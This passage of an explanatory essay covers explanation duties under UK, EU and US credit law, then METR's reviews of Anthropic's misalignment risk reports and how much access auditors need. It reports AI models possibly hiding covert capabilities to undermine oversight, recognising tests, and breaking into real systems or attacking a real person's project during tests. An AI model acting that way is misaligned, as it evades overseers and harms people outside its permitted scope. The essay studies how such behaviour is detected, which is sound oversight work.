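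The ICO's other advice is better suited to the problem. The ICO tells organisations to prefer interpretable models when they use social or demographic data. If they use a surrogate, it tells them to make clear to the people affected that the surrogate doesn't give the full picture.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

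A surrogate can't explain the system's role. If a bank employee sees a low score and refuses a loan, the system's role depends on whether the employee ever overrules the score, and a model of the score contains no information about that. A surrogate might do better at explaining the "main elements" of a decision, because that phrase is looser than "actually applied." But if it names an element that played no part, the explanation is false, and it's hard to see how a false explanation could count as meaningful.

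Article 86 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have changed. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

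### The reasons a US lender must give

US law requires lenders to disclose the factors behind a refusal, but not their whole decision procedure. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, applicants are entitled to the specific principal reasons. The regulation's official commentary requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored." A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low, but it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against them.

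A surrogate could therefore supply legally adequate reasons while being wrong about how the system combines its inputs, as long as it picked out the right factors, which high fidelity doesn't guarantee. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Under the sum rule that imitates the lender with two cutoffs, people who only just pass average about 0.67 on each score. An applicant with scores of 0.6 and 0.45 is below that on both, so a notice based on the sum rule might list both. But the lender rejected the applicant only because of the second score, since the first had passed its cutoff.

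This method suits a traditional scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor and adds them up. When the effect of one factor depends on another, there may be no separate points to compare.

In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took the position that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by pointing out that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand," in the words of the law firm Krieg DeVault. In a footnote, the bureau noted that methods that explain a model after the fact only approximate it. The bureau did not forbid these methods, but lenders would have to be able to validate the approximations, which might not be possible for less interpretable models.

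So under the circular, a lender could use a surrogate's reasons only if it could show that they were accurate. An overall fidelity score would not show that the reasons were accurate for an individual applicant. Unlike the outsiders who modelled COMPAS, the lender can run a better test by changing one applicant's data and running the real system again.

The CFPB has since withdrawn the circular. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) announced the withdrawal of many of the guidance documents the bureau had issued since 2011, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists Circular 2022-03 among them. The withdrawal took effect on May 12, 2025, but the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes it as "not necessarily final" because the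 bureau planned to keep reviewing the documents.

The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of the documents it withdrew. A lender that relied on an unvalidated surrogate would therefore still take a risk, though it would no longer go against current CFPB guidance.

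### METR's review of a safety case

A lender can check the reasons for a decision by rerunning it. Showing that an AI model is safe is harder, because developers have to make claims about situations that haven't happened and tendencies nobody has seen.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses eight main claims to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. (A misaligned model has goals or tendencies that conflict with what its developers intended.) One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training methods, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Most of this evidence is about how models behave.

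Good behaviour is evidence of good tendencies only to the extent that bad ones would have shown up. Anthropic therefore argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight. To see why this matters, suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that the tests never give false alarms. A clean result reduces that chance to about 1% if the tests would catch the tendency 90% of the time, but only to about 7% if they would catch it 30% of the time.

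METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July 2026. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested.

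METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in March, in a review of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR worried that the alignment assessment might be less sensitive than it seemed because the model could recognise tests. The assessment had also missed some minor misaligned behaviour, which suggested there might be more. Known misses are valuable because they are among the few direct signs of how often a method fails. METR was more confident in its conclusion because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about harm under similar use, but much weaker evidence about what the model would do with more power or a rare opportunity.

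An argument from limited capability doesn't require knowing a model's intentions, because a model that couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan would not be very dangerous even if its intentions were bad. METR relied partly on this kind of argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and it depends on tests hard enough to reveal a model's limits.

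Such tests are getting harder to make. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. On a separate research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success and which information to focus on. METR concluded from all its evidence that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The evaluation covered research rather than sabotage, but anyone arguing that a model is incapable of sabotage will face the same shortage of hard tasks.

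Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but did neither. In response to its comments, METR clarified some wording and improved part of its method, without changing its conclusions. Anthropic had also acknowledged some of the same weaknesses in its own report. Its list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much confidence the evidence justifies, given these weaknesses.

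### How much auditors need to see

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see much more. Auditors with black-box access can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. With white-box access to its weights and activations, they can find harmful inputs more efficiently, study its internal mechanisms, and retrain it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

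METR's access to Anthropic increased during 2026. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1's research abilities mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office space, and gave up the right to veto publication of their risk analyses.

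METR had greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October review covered a different section of the risk report, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

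Access to non-public evidence did not remove the uncertainty. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions.

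For many claims, well-designed behavioural tests are enough. Auditors who send a lender pairs of applications that differ only in the applicants' sex can prove discrimination without seeing any code. AISI observed Mythos 5's behaviour and established that it would attack a real person's project. One clear failure refutes a claim that a system never fails in a certain way, and a large random sample can put an upper bound on how often it fails under similar conditions. Outsiders can also repeat such tests, which they can't do with a confidential review.

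White-box methods have problems too. A probe can detect information that a network never uses, and a network can have thousands of circuits that all pass the usual tests. An auditor who looked inside a model and found nothing wrong would still need to know how often the method misses problems. Access to a model's internals is most valuable when its behaviour leaves open a few specific explanations that predict clearly different internal measurements. A small number of trials may then be enough to distinguish them.

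Behavioural tests are weakest at showing that something is absent, such as a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances. The case for giving auditors more access is strong here, but they may need access to records rather than weights. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, looked at one problem of this kind. How agents behave inside a company depends partly on what the company allows them to do and how it monitors them, neither of which is in a model's weights.

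Records can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

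Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search would have found similar ones, but it is weaker evidence about incidents that left none of the signs used in the initial scan.
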